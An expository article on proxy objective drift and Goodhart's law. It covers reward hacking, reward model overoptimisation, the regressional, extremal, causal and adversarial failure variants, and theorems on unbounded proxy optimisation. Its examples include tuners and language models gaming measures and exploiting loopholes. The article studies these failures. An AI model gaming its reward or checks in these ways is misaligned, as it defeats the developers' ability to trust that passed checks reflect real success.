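# Proxy objective drift when optimisation continues beyond the specification that was checked

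## What it means for a system to drift from a verified target

Proxy objective drift is a way an engineered system can fail after passing its checks. Engineers first verify that the system meets a written requirement. They, or an automatic process they set up, then keep optimising it for something easy to measure, such as running time, a test score or user ratings. The measurement keeps improving while the system gradually loses the behaviour the engineers verified. This can happen to neural networks, industrial controllers, ordinary programs and AI agents that rewrite parts of themselves. The name is descriptive rather than an established term, and work on the problem is scattered across reinforcement learning, language model training, software verification and safe control.

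### A sorting routine tuned for speed

A hypothetical company needs a routine that sorts its orders by customer number. A specification is an explicit statement of what a system must do or must never do, and it can be a formula, a test suite, a safety rule or written instructions. The specification for this routine requires the output to be in ascending order of customer number and to contain exactly the records that went in. Reviewers read the code and run it on 10,000 random lists of up to a million orders each, with customer numbers up to two billion, and it passes. The checked target is the behaviour they have established for this version and these inputs.

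The company wants more than the specification requires. It wants correct invoices and code that the next programmer can follow. It also needs orders from the same customer to stay in the sequence they arrived, because the billing program relies on that. Nobody wrote this requirement down, but the routine happens to meet it. All of these belong to the true objective, which is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it.

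The company now uses an automatic tuner to make the code faster. The tuner changes the code, times the result on 200 lists from last month's business, and keeps the change if the time falls. Running time is the proxy objective, the measurable quantity that the tuner optimises in place of the true objective. Optimisation pressure is the amount of optimisation the tuner does, which one might measure in changes tried or hours run.

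The tuner first makes a real improvement by removing a needless copy of the list. It then switches to a faster sorting method that mixes up the sequence of orders from the same customer. Because no customer number in the 200 lists exceeds 65,535, it later adopts an even faster version that compares only the last 16 bits of each number, which misplaces customers with larger numbers. Running time has fallen at every step, but the routine now breaks the first clause of its specification on lists that the reviewers had seen it sort correctly. Drift is this growing departure from the checked target while the proxy objective is stable or improving.

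Overoptimisation is the stage at which further gains on the proxy objective lower the true objective. It often occurs with drift, but either can occur without the other. Jumbling one customer's orders harms the company but breaks neither clause of the specification, so it is overoptimisation without drift. A change that fails only on lists nobody will ever send would be drift without harm. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a similar example for AI coding agents, in which the instruction "make it fast" goes along with good engineering at normal effort, but under hard optimisation the agent writes fast code that nobody can maintain.

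### What a check establishes

A passed check applies only to the version of the system, the range of inputs and the properties that were checked. Once the tuner changes a line of the program, someone has to repeat the tests or show that the change cannot affect those properties. In the example, the reviewers checked lists of up to a million orders. They had reason to expect the program to handle two million correctly, but had not shown this. They checked order and completeness, so the pass was no evidence about memory use or the sequence of one customer's orders. A mathematical proof can cover every possible list, which testing cannot, but it still applies only to one version of the program and the properties written in the specification.

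The proxy needs its own check, because people usually pick one that tracked the true objective in the past, and the past also covers only a limited range of cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this problem using a measurable proxy M and a target V. A positive correlation between M and V in some reference sample does not show that whatever maximises M will also maximise V, so designers should validate a proxy under the selection pressure that it will guide. For the sorting routine, that means inspecting what the tuner produces after ten thousand changes, since it is not enough to know that fast routines tend to be well written. The same passage notes that some proxies never become harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always hurt.

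### Three ways to leave a check behind

Sometimes people stop enforcing the specification. Suppose the tuner at first runs the reviewers' tests on each candidate and discards the failures. The tests take an hour, so an engineer switches them off, and the tuner then selects candidates for speed alone. Control engineers face the same situation when they train a controller behind a shield, a runtime filter that blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety rule, and then remove the shield.

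In other cases the specification stays in force but the system changes. The tests are as strict as before, but the reviewers checked version 1 and the company now runs version 40. The usual remedy is a gate, a check that each proposed change must pass before anyone accepts it. Gates are hardest to place around self-evolving agents, which change their own weights, memory, tools or instructions after deployment, because there may be no release at which to hold a review.

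Finally, optimisation can change behaviour that the check never covered. The tests run on every version and every version passes, but the tuner gains speed by mishandling cases the tests don't include. For instance, if the longest list in the test suite has a million orders, the tuner might reserve a fixed block of memory for that many and drop any that don't fit. "Drift" is a slightly loose term here, because nobody had checked longer lists and the program still meets the target that was checked. However, passing the tests no longer means that it meets the specification. Researchers expose this gap with held-out tests, which they derive from the same specification and never show to the optimiser.

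### Terms from machine learning

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program acts in some environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts itself so as to collect more reward over time. Nobody has to show it the right action. The rule by which it chooses its actions or outputs, usually a neural network, is its policy. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

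$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward is usually better treated as a proxy for the true objective than as its definition, because designers can seldom write down a reward that captures a complex real task. In their experiments, which all use small artificial environments, they know both the true reward and the proxy. They increase the optimisation pressure by weakening a term that keeps the policy partly random, and check whether the true return rises and then falls as the policy gets better at the proxy. This happened in 19.3% of the experiments.

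For a task like writing a helpful answer, nobody can write the reward by hand, so developers ask people which of two outputs they prefer and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. This score is the proxy objective. Like the reviewers' tests, the reward model covers a limited range of outputs, those similar to the ones people rated, and training against it moves the policy towards outputs outside that range. As Karwowski and colleagues note, a reward model that is accurate on its training data may therefore fail to produce good behaviour.

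KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a trained policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that of its starting point. If the starting policy π₀ gives output y the probability π₀(y), and the trained policy gives it π(y), then

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Suppose a model starts out giving two answers to a question equally often. If training leaves the split unchanged, the divergence is zero. At 90 to 10 it is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and if the model gives only one of the answers it is about 0.69. Researchers use the divergence to gauge optimisation pressure, and they also subtract a multiple of it from the reward to limit how far the model moves. It measures only the size of the change, so it can be the same whether the answers get better or worse.

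### Failures that resemble drift

A specification can be wrong from the start. If the company had asked only for ascending order, a routine that returned an empty list would have passed on the first day. That is not drift, and the fix is to rewrite the specification. Karwowski and colleagues make a similar distinction within reward gaming, their term for an agent finding an unintended way to raise its reward. They use Goodhart's name only for cases in which optimisation helps at first and does harm past some threshold. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the rule about keeping one customer's orders in sequence was also missing from the start, but its absence did no damage until the tuner optimised further.

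A system's environment can also change while the system stays the same. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) describes a factory that trains a control program on fixed-length episodes and then installs it on a production line that runs continuously, where the readings slowly shift over months. People often call this change in the data drift as well. Stopping all further optimisation would prevent proxy objective drift, but it would not help the factory.

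The failure hardest to tell apart from drift is one where the system learned the wrong goal from the start. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin at the far right of each level. The agent collected the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before. It had learned to go right, and no test with the coin at the right-hand end could have distinguished that goal from reaching the coin. The reward was not at fault, and Koch and colleagues point out that this failure can occur even when the reward is perfectly specified. Nobody optimised the agent further between the good result and the bad one. More varied training reduced the failure. The more often the researchers placed the coin randomly during training, up to 11%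 of the time, the less often the agent ran past it at test time.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a measure becomes less reliable when it is used as a target comes from economics and the social sciences. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets, and each country chose the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. Britain adopted a new approach in 1971, which the economist Charles Goodhart later described as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in a paper reprinted as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down. The oil shock and high inflation could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics tends to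 break down once it is used "for control purposes". A first-person account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell described this problem in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976, reprinted as Campbell 2011), a version of which he presented in Hungary in May 1974. He argued that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but some of the anecdotes closely resemble drift. Soviet planners had several useful indices of factory output until they turned them into goals. A nail factory judged by weight then made the largest nails, and one judged by number made the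 smallest. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests may be good indicators under normal teaching, when they serve as a check, but lose their value once the scores become the aim and the test becomes a proxy objective under pressure.

The sentence most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities.

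Unlike the people in these cases, a tuner has no reason to game a number, but Goodhart's law still applies to it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) show why in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Two of the four variants they distinguish require only selection on an imperfect measure.

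### Other uses of the word

The terminology is still unsettled. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, treats "goal drift", in which a system's objectives change over time, and "proxy gaming", in which it exploits an imperfect metric, as related but distinct. Proxy objective drift has elements of both. In research on AI agents, goal drift usually means an agent's tendency to stray step by step from its original objective, as *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) defines it, often without any training. *Agent Drift* (2026) stresses that the agents' weights stay fixed and that the change comes from the conversation and shared memory they accumulate. The paper still draws parallels with reward gaming, since the agents keep producing fluent text and finishing tasks while accuracy suffers. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tests more narrowly whether an agent that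 has pursued profit for 15 steps will switch when its instructions change to cutting emissions.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) examines a case closer to the removal of a specification, in which agents work under sustained pressure with instructions that omit the purpose of the task. Stating the purpose did not eliminate breaches, which still occurred in two of fifteen runs.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers lack a general criterion for goal drift, and that existing measures are early and unstandardised. It singles out the difficulty of telling drift from acceptable adaptation, such as when an agent reorders its priorities in response to new intelligence. A verified target helps testers detect a change in behaviour, because it supplies a dated record to compare against, but whether the change is welcome still depends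 on the true objective.

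## Four ways a proxy fails under optimisation

A proxy can diverge from its goal for several reasons, and a fix for one can fail against another. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish noise in the measure (regressional), extreme cases where an old relationship no longer holds (extremal), interventions that break the relationship (causal) and other agents with their own goals (adversarial). In their model, a system can be in many states, each with a true value G and a measured value M. The optimiser cannot see G, so accepts only states where M reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure. For the sorting routine, the states are candidate versions of the program and M is the running time saved.

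### Regressional: picking the best of N

Suppose the tuner writes N candidates and times each one once. Their true savings follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4 milliseconds. Other jobs on the machine disturb the timing, which adds an independent normal error X with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds. The variances add to 16 + 9 = 25, so measured savings have a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds.

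The tuner keeps the candidate with the largest measured saving. The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000, and multiplying by 5 gives the winner's expected score. The true part of a score m is, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\, m = \frac{16}{25}\, m = 0.64\,m.$$

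| Candidates | Winner's measured saving (ms) | True saving (ms) | Error (ms) | True saving if the tuner could see G (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |

So 36% of the winner's score is error, however many candidates there are. This bias comes entirely from choosing the winner by its score. The timer is unbiased, so a candidate chosen before the timing would have an expected error of zero.

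Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, since an inexact measure always diverges from the goal among the top scorers. But it is fairly mild here, because the true saving keeps rising with N. The tuner should still take the fastest candidate, and the company should expect a smaller saving than the one measured. This depends on the error having thin tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that if very large errors are common enough, selecting harder on the measure can harm the goal.

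The same effect can make a gate less reliable. Suppose the gate is a set of random tests that catches versions with a certain kind of fault 95 times in 100. That may be good enough for one version. But if the tuner submits 100 versions with that kind of fault, about five will genuinely pass, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

### Extremal: leaving the range where the proxy worked

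A proxy can also fail without any noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model that learned that longer answers are better because this was true throughout its training data.

Suppose the true quality of an answer is 10L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words. Quality rises up to 500 words, then falls, reaching zero at 1,000. People rate only answers of 50 to 150 words. In that range, the straight line 0.75 + 8L is always within a quarter of a point of the true quality, so a reward model that learns this line will pass any test on similar answers. But it gives a 500-word answer a score of about 41 when the true quality is 25, and a 1,000-word answer about 81 when the true quality is zero.

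Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*, meaning that the true relationship is the same everywhere but the simplified version is accurate only near the original data. They separate it from a *change in regime*, where the relationship itself is different beyond some boundary. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its tolerance, which changes the link between measured wind and damage at the top of the scale. The sorting routine has a similar boundary, the shortest time in which any correct program can sort the lists on a given machine. A faster version that stays above that time may simply be better engineered, but any version below it must be skipping part of the job, as the one that compared only 16 bits of each customer number did.

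*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures can appear suddenly. Repeating the original check gives no warning, because a reviewer who retests the reward model on answers of 50 to 150 words will find it as accurate as before.

### Causal: moving the measure without the goal

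Suppose a company's well-commented modules average 2 bugs and its poorly commented ones average 8. Careful programmers there tend to write more comments and make fewer mistakes, but the comments themselves don't prevent bugs. The company can expect 2 bugs if it picks an existing well-commented module, but still 8 if it runs a tool that inserts comments into a poorly commented one.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this is *metric manipulation*, because the tool sets the measure directly. An optimiser can also act on an intermediate step between the goal and the measure. Fixing bugs reduces crashes and therefore complaints, but software that restarts itself before anyone notices a crash also reduces complaints, without fixing any bugs. Or the optimiser can act on a cause that the goal and the measure share. Scores on two school tests may correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking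 tests, and a teacher who trains everyone in that skill weakens the correlation. The pupils may be no worse off, but further coaching will achieve less.

The tuner could manipulate its metric by storing the sorted results for the 200 timing lists and looking them up. The measured time would drop to almost nothing, but sorting any other list would take as long as before. The reviewers' earlier timings would still have been accurate when taken, because the program did not yet treat the timing lists differently from any others.

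### Adversarial: when someone else knows the measure

Suppose a contractor offers a company 100 modules. Their true quality runs from 1 to 5, with 20 modules at each level. The company's test measures quality but adds a point for one data layout and subtracts a point for another, and half the modules at each level use each layout. The contractor knows this and wants to sell licences for its own library, so it builds the library into the 50 modules with the favoured layout. The company buys the 20 top scorers, which are the modules of quality 4 and 5 with the favoured layout, and all 20 contain the library. If the company could have chosen by true quality, it would have bought the 20 modules of quality 5, and only 10 of those contain the library.

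Manheim and Garrabrant use a model of this kind for Campbell's law. The contractor's placement is unrelated to quality. It relies on the company's own selection and would gain the contractor little if the company bought at random.

They treat incentives separately as the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts a similar case from French colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid for rat tails, so rat catchers cut them off and released the rats to breed. Automated optimisers can be exploited in the same way. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of electricity markets that set production and prices by a known formula. A company that owns power plants or lines can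 time maintenance to shift prices in its favour, as Enron legally did.

The other party may be the optimised system itself. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies language models that exploit gaps in regulations after reinforcement learning. Nobody instructs them to do this, but it raises their reward. Whether this counts as adversarial is debatable. Gao and colleagues reserve that label for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and thought their own 2022 models were too weak to do so. A model that finds a loophole by trial and error fits the extremal description about as well. The adversarial label fits better if the model has its own goal and acts on what it knows about how people will select. In that case, the more the model knows about the gate, the weaker the evidence that passing it provides.

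### How much optimisation each variant needs

The regressional effect appears at the first selection. Even when the tuner chooses between only two candidates, the winner's expected score is 2.8 milliseconds, of which 1.0 is error.

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation is strong enough to push a system outside the familiar range. A single very wide search can do this, while continued optimisation does it in steps that each look harmless. If every round of training makes answers 5% longer, starting from 100 words, true quality improves for 33 rounds and then declines. By round 48 the answers are worse than no answer. A careful review at round 10 would find a good system and a proxy that still rose with true quality. Of the four variants, this one most closely resembles gradual drift.

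A causal failure needs no selection, and one intervention is enough to produce it, as when the comments tool did its damage in a single run. Adversarial failure depends on when the other party acts. The contractor prepared its modules in advance, so the company's first purchase went wrong. Where people respond to an incentive, the damage can build up as they learn, and it may continue after the company has stopped tuning.

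### Does the classification hold up?

One could object that the regressional variant isn't a Goodhart effect, because the relationship between measure and goal doesn't collapse. In the timing example, each measured millisecond saved corresponds on average to 0.64 true milliseconds saved, at every level of selection. The correlation does shrink, from 0.8 among all candidates to about 0.38 among the fastest 1%, because the remaining candidates differ little in measured time and the noise matters more. But a company deciding whether to keep optimising should care more about the rate than the correlation. Since the rate stays constant, the regressional variant is a reason to discount scores rather than to stop.

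The variants are also hard to separate. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, and Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of them. A reward model that favours length fails in the extremal way if longer answers are better only up to a point, and in the causal way if informative answers just happen to be long. Gao and colleagues expect causal failure to look like regressional failure in their data, so plotting true quality against the score would not tell those two apart. An experiment could do so by padding some answers with empty sentences and checking whether people like them any better.

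The scheme does make some predictions. If the errors are normal and only the regressional effect is present, the formula above implies that the true reward cannot fall as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, and concluded that either the errors were not normal or another variant was present. They think the extremal variant was mainly responsible. They also derive, under simplifying assumptions, that periodically retraining the reward model on fresh feedback should reduce the extremal loss and leave the regressional loss unchanged. Still, they assigned the causes after seeing the curves, and the four categories alone are not enough to predict how much optimisation a proxy can withstand.

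Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* instead classifies the failures by whether the optimiser was wrong about structure (which variables affect which), function (the form of the relationship) or the distribution of the random parts. Causal failure is then an error of structure, extremal failure is an error of function, and adversarial failure is a case of the world changing between learning and acting. The typology also classifies errors by when they arose. One category, in which the optimiser's picture was accurate until its own action made it wrong, describes much of what happens after a proxy passes a check.

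Mateusz holds that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding causes, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant say that the causal variant requires no misunderstanding. They define failure differently. Manheim and Garrabrant count it as a failure when a builder breaks the old relationship between site and wind speed by putting up many windmills, even if the builder knows exactly how windmills slow the wind. Mateusz counts this as a failure only if the builder, on seeing the result, would have chosen differently.

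*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) instead classifies failures by outcome, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies them by what the model exploits, from surface features of an answer up to the evaluator and the environment. The second scheme probably helps more in locating a fault in a particular training system, though it explains less about why the fault appeared.

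The adversarial category is the least developed, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledged there was more to explore. Manheim later replaced it with five kinds of multi-agent failure, not all of which involve an adversary. In "accidental steering", agents jointly push a system past a threshold that none would have reached alone. Two pricing programs on Amazon, each following a simple rule based on prices, raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Checking either program by itself would not have revealed the problem.

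All four variants also assume a definite goal. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that a committee may want incompatible things, in which case there is no single goal for a measure to track. *Building less-flawed metrics*, a later paper with nearly the same title, lists four main causes of failure, including confusion about the goal, which the original classification does not cover.

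### Which remedy answers which variant

The company can correct for noise by discounting the winner's score, which *Embedded Agency* sums up as "just use Bayes", or by timing the winner again. Timing every candidate twice and averaging would raise the share of the winner's score that is real from 64% to 78%. None of these methods helps with the reward model that favours long answers, because its error is the same at every reading. The remedy there is to collect ratings of longer answers or to limit how far training optimises the model's score. Manheim suggests using a measure to set a standard that people must meet, rather than as a quantity to maximise.

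Manheim recommends addressing causal failures by working out in advance why the measure and the goal are correlated. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) applies this to systems that score chains of reasoning to find good ones. It traces reward hacking to features that influence both the reasoning and the score, and corrects for them without retraining the model that generates the reasoning or the one that scores it.

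Secrecy, random weighting and choosing the measure after the fact all make a test harder to game. But Manheim warns that people may distrust a secret standard, and that choosing the measure late gives the evaluator room for favouritism or corruption. Limits on optimisation do little against gaming. A quantiliser, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the best, can prevent accidental overoptimisation, but Manheim notes that it does not protect against an agent that exploits it. In the contractor example, a company that chose at random among the 20 top scorers would get the library every time.

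Held-out tests help with more than one variant, because they give a new measurement of a program that won by luck and expose one that has stored the answers to the timing lists. But if the held-out lists also come from last month's business, with no customer number above 65,535, the 16-bit routine will pass every test.

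## Theorems on pushing a proxy without limit

The four variants describe how a proxy can fail, but not how bad the outcome gets if the optimiser never stops. Researchers have worked this out for several simplified models. In some, performance on the goal keeps improving forever, and in others it becomes infinitely bad, mostly because the models make different assumptions.

### A measure made of goal plus error

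The simplest model is the one from the timing example, where the measure M is the goal G plus an error ξ. The optimiser starts with a large pool of candidates and keeps those with M above a threshold m. Optimising without limit means continuing to raise m. How the optimiser finds its candidates doesn't matter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume in most of their theorems that the measure's error is independent of the goal. They ask whether the measure and the goal still correlate among the top scorers on the measure. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation drops to about zero and further optimisation is useless, while in the strong form it turns negative and further optimisation does harm. Which form appears depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions, or how quickly extreme values become rare.

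If a goal value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.2, the average goal value among the selected candidates rises with the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.81 and stays there. Raising the threshold further selects larger errors but does not change the distribution of goal values. A power-law error has a thicker tail, because the chance of an error above x shrinks only as a power of x. With this error, the average goal value rises at first and then falls back to 0.5, the average for a random pick. At extreme thresholds, candidates pass because of a huge error, and a goal value of at most 1 has little effect on which ones are selected.

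El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough threshold for selection when errors are thick-tailed. Keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal in the whole pool. For ρ = 0.9 the threshold is 48%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. But if the goal has a thicker tail than the error, the measure remains excellent under any amount of selection. Even in one numerical example where the error had the thicker tail, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

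### Errors that depend on the goal

The assumption that the error is independent of the goal is hard to defend for an optimiser that cuts corners. The sorting routine that compared only 16 bits gained its speed by giving up correctness, so its error and its goal were linked. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and classify outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal.

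| Form | Correlation among top scorers | Goal as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The two papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. The power-law example that ends at 0.5 is strong by the earlier definition, because the correlation turns negative, but weak by the later one.

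Their first result covers a goal and an error that jointly follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. If a is larger than b, then for high thresholds

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \sim \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

When c = 0, the slope follows the formula from the timing example, where the true saving kept growing while the correlation shrank, which is the benign form. For a = 4 and b = 1, the average goal is about 0.8m and the correlation among the top scorers falls roughly as 4.5/m. A covariance of 1 lowers the slope from 0.8 to 0.71, because the error then makes up more of each high score, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1.

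Without the condition that a exceeds b, the slope can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, it is −0.25, and the goal would fall without limit as the proxy increased. But the covariance between proxy and goal is a + c, which is −0.5 here, so an ordinary check of the whole pool before any selection would expose the problem. Under normal distributions, then, a goal that rises with the proxy before selection never starts to fall as the proxy increases, even when error and goal depend on each other.

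In the second example, the goal follows an exponential rather than a normal distribution, with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is small. The chance of an error above x is x^(−k), so a larger k means a lighter tail. When the threshold m is high, the average goal among the selected candidates is about m^(−k), which approaches the minimum as m rises. At a threshold of 10, the average is about 0.01 if k = 2 and 0.0001 if k = 4. It therefore falls faster when the tail is lighter, which is surprising given that heavy tails caused the problem when the error was independent of the goal. This happens because an error of 10 is rarer under a lighter tail and occurs only where the goal is even closer to zero.

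This result is surprising only if optimisation pressure is measured by the threshold m. The share of candidates that score above m is also about m^(−k), so a threshold of 10 keeps one candidate in 100 when k = 2 and one in 10,000 when k = 4. An optimiser that keeps the best one in 10,000 gets an average goal of about 0.0001 for both values of k.

The outcome can be even worse when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average value of the goal falls to minus infinity as the proxy is pushed higher, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. Only the tails of the error distribution differ, and they are thickest for the worst candidates. Comparing the mean and variance of the errors on good and bad candidates would therefore not reveal the problem.

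El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate how such errors might arise. A recommender learns from a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and its designers underestimate this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, predicted and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest predicted score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that tests on fixed data miss the system's later effects on its users.

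### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, start from a cause of error instead of a distribution. People care about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each, but the robot's objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually gets as close as it can to the highest possible proxy value.

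In an example with two attributes, a video feed produces advertising revenue x and user well-being y, which compete for the same attention, so x + y cannot exceed 4. The loss people suffer on each attribute halves with each unit gained and doubles with each unit lost, which gives the utility U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y). The robot's objective includes only x.

| Revenue x (the proxy) | Well-being y | True utility |
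|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −64.00 |

The first two units of revenue increase utility. By x = 4 that gain is gone, and after that the loss roughly doubles with each further unit. If well-being can fall without limit, so can utility. If something stops well-being from falling below y = 1, the robot ends at x = 3 with a utility of −0.63, which is higher than where it began.

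Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general theorem with the same two elements. Optimising any such incomplete proxy without limit pushes utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when every sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility at least u must be compact for every u.) Diminishing returns like those in the table are enough. If people instead valued revenue and well-being at a constant rate, with U = x + y, the robot could trade one for the other for ever and utility would stay at 4. In the paper's example of a recommender with four attributes, optimising any two eventually leaves people worse off than at the start.

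Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that a proxy can respond to every attribute and merely be cruder than human values. Their own model comes closer than the others to describing a system that passes a check and then faces more optimisation. In it, researchers verify that an agent's values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of all possible states, then deploy the agent, and its optimising power grows without limit.

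They prove that if humans regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass this check whenever β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states. Tolerating one wrong state is enough, because it may be the state the agent values most. Their example is an agent that sets two railway switches. On a scale from 0 to 1, humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0. One of the optimisers in the paper weights each setting by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for it and k is the optimising power. If the settings start with equal probabilities, average human value is 0.50 at k = 0, 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, and the check would have to be right about all of them.

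If humans do consider some states perfect, the requirement is looser, because the agent may then settle on one of those states. Cross and colleagues find that in a continuous world, where the check ignores small differences in value, no degree of strictness rules out every catastrophic agent.

These results show that such an agent can pass a check, but they leave open how likely training is to produce one. They also concern a check that counts disagreements and gives all states equal weight. A reviewer who asked only which setting the railway agent ranked highest would have found the crash immediately. A check aimed at the states that optimisation favours could therefore do much better than one spread evenly, if reviewers can identify those states.

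### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether some proxies are safe under any optimisation at all. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing the proxy return can never lower the true return.

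Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can act at random, this proxy is hackable too. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times in ten scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

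Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. If all randomised policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. A policy's return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. Outside these two cases, some small change in behaviour raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. This holds even if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, because small changes in every direction are still possible among them. If the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

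Under this definition, one tiny reversal between two policies that no optimiser would ever visit makes a proxy hackable. The definition also covers harmless cases, such as a proxy that undervalues an excellent policy that training never finds. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* concedes that the definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. It recommends using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy. This puts the check after the optimisation, whereas drift can arise when optimisation continues after the check.

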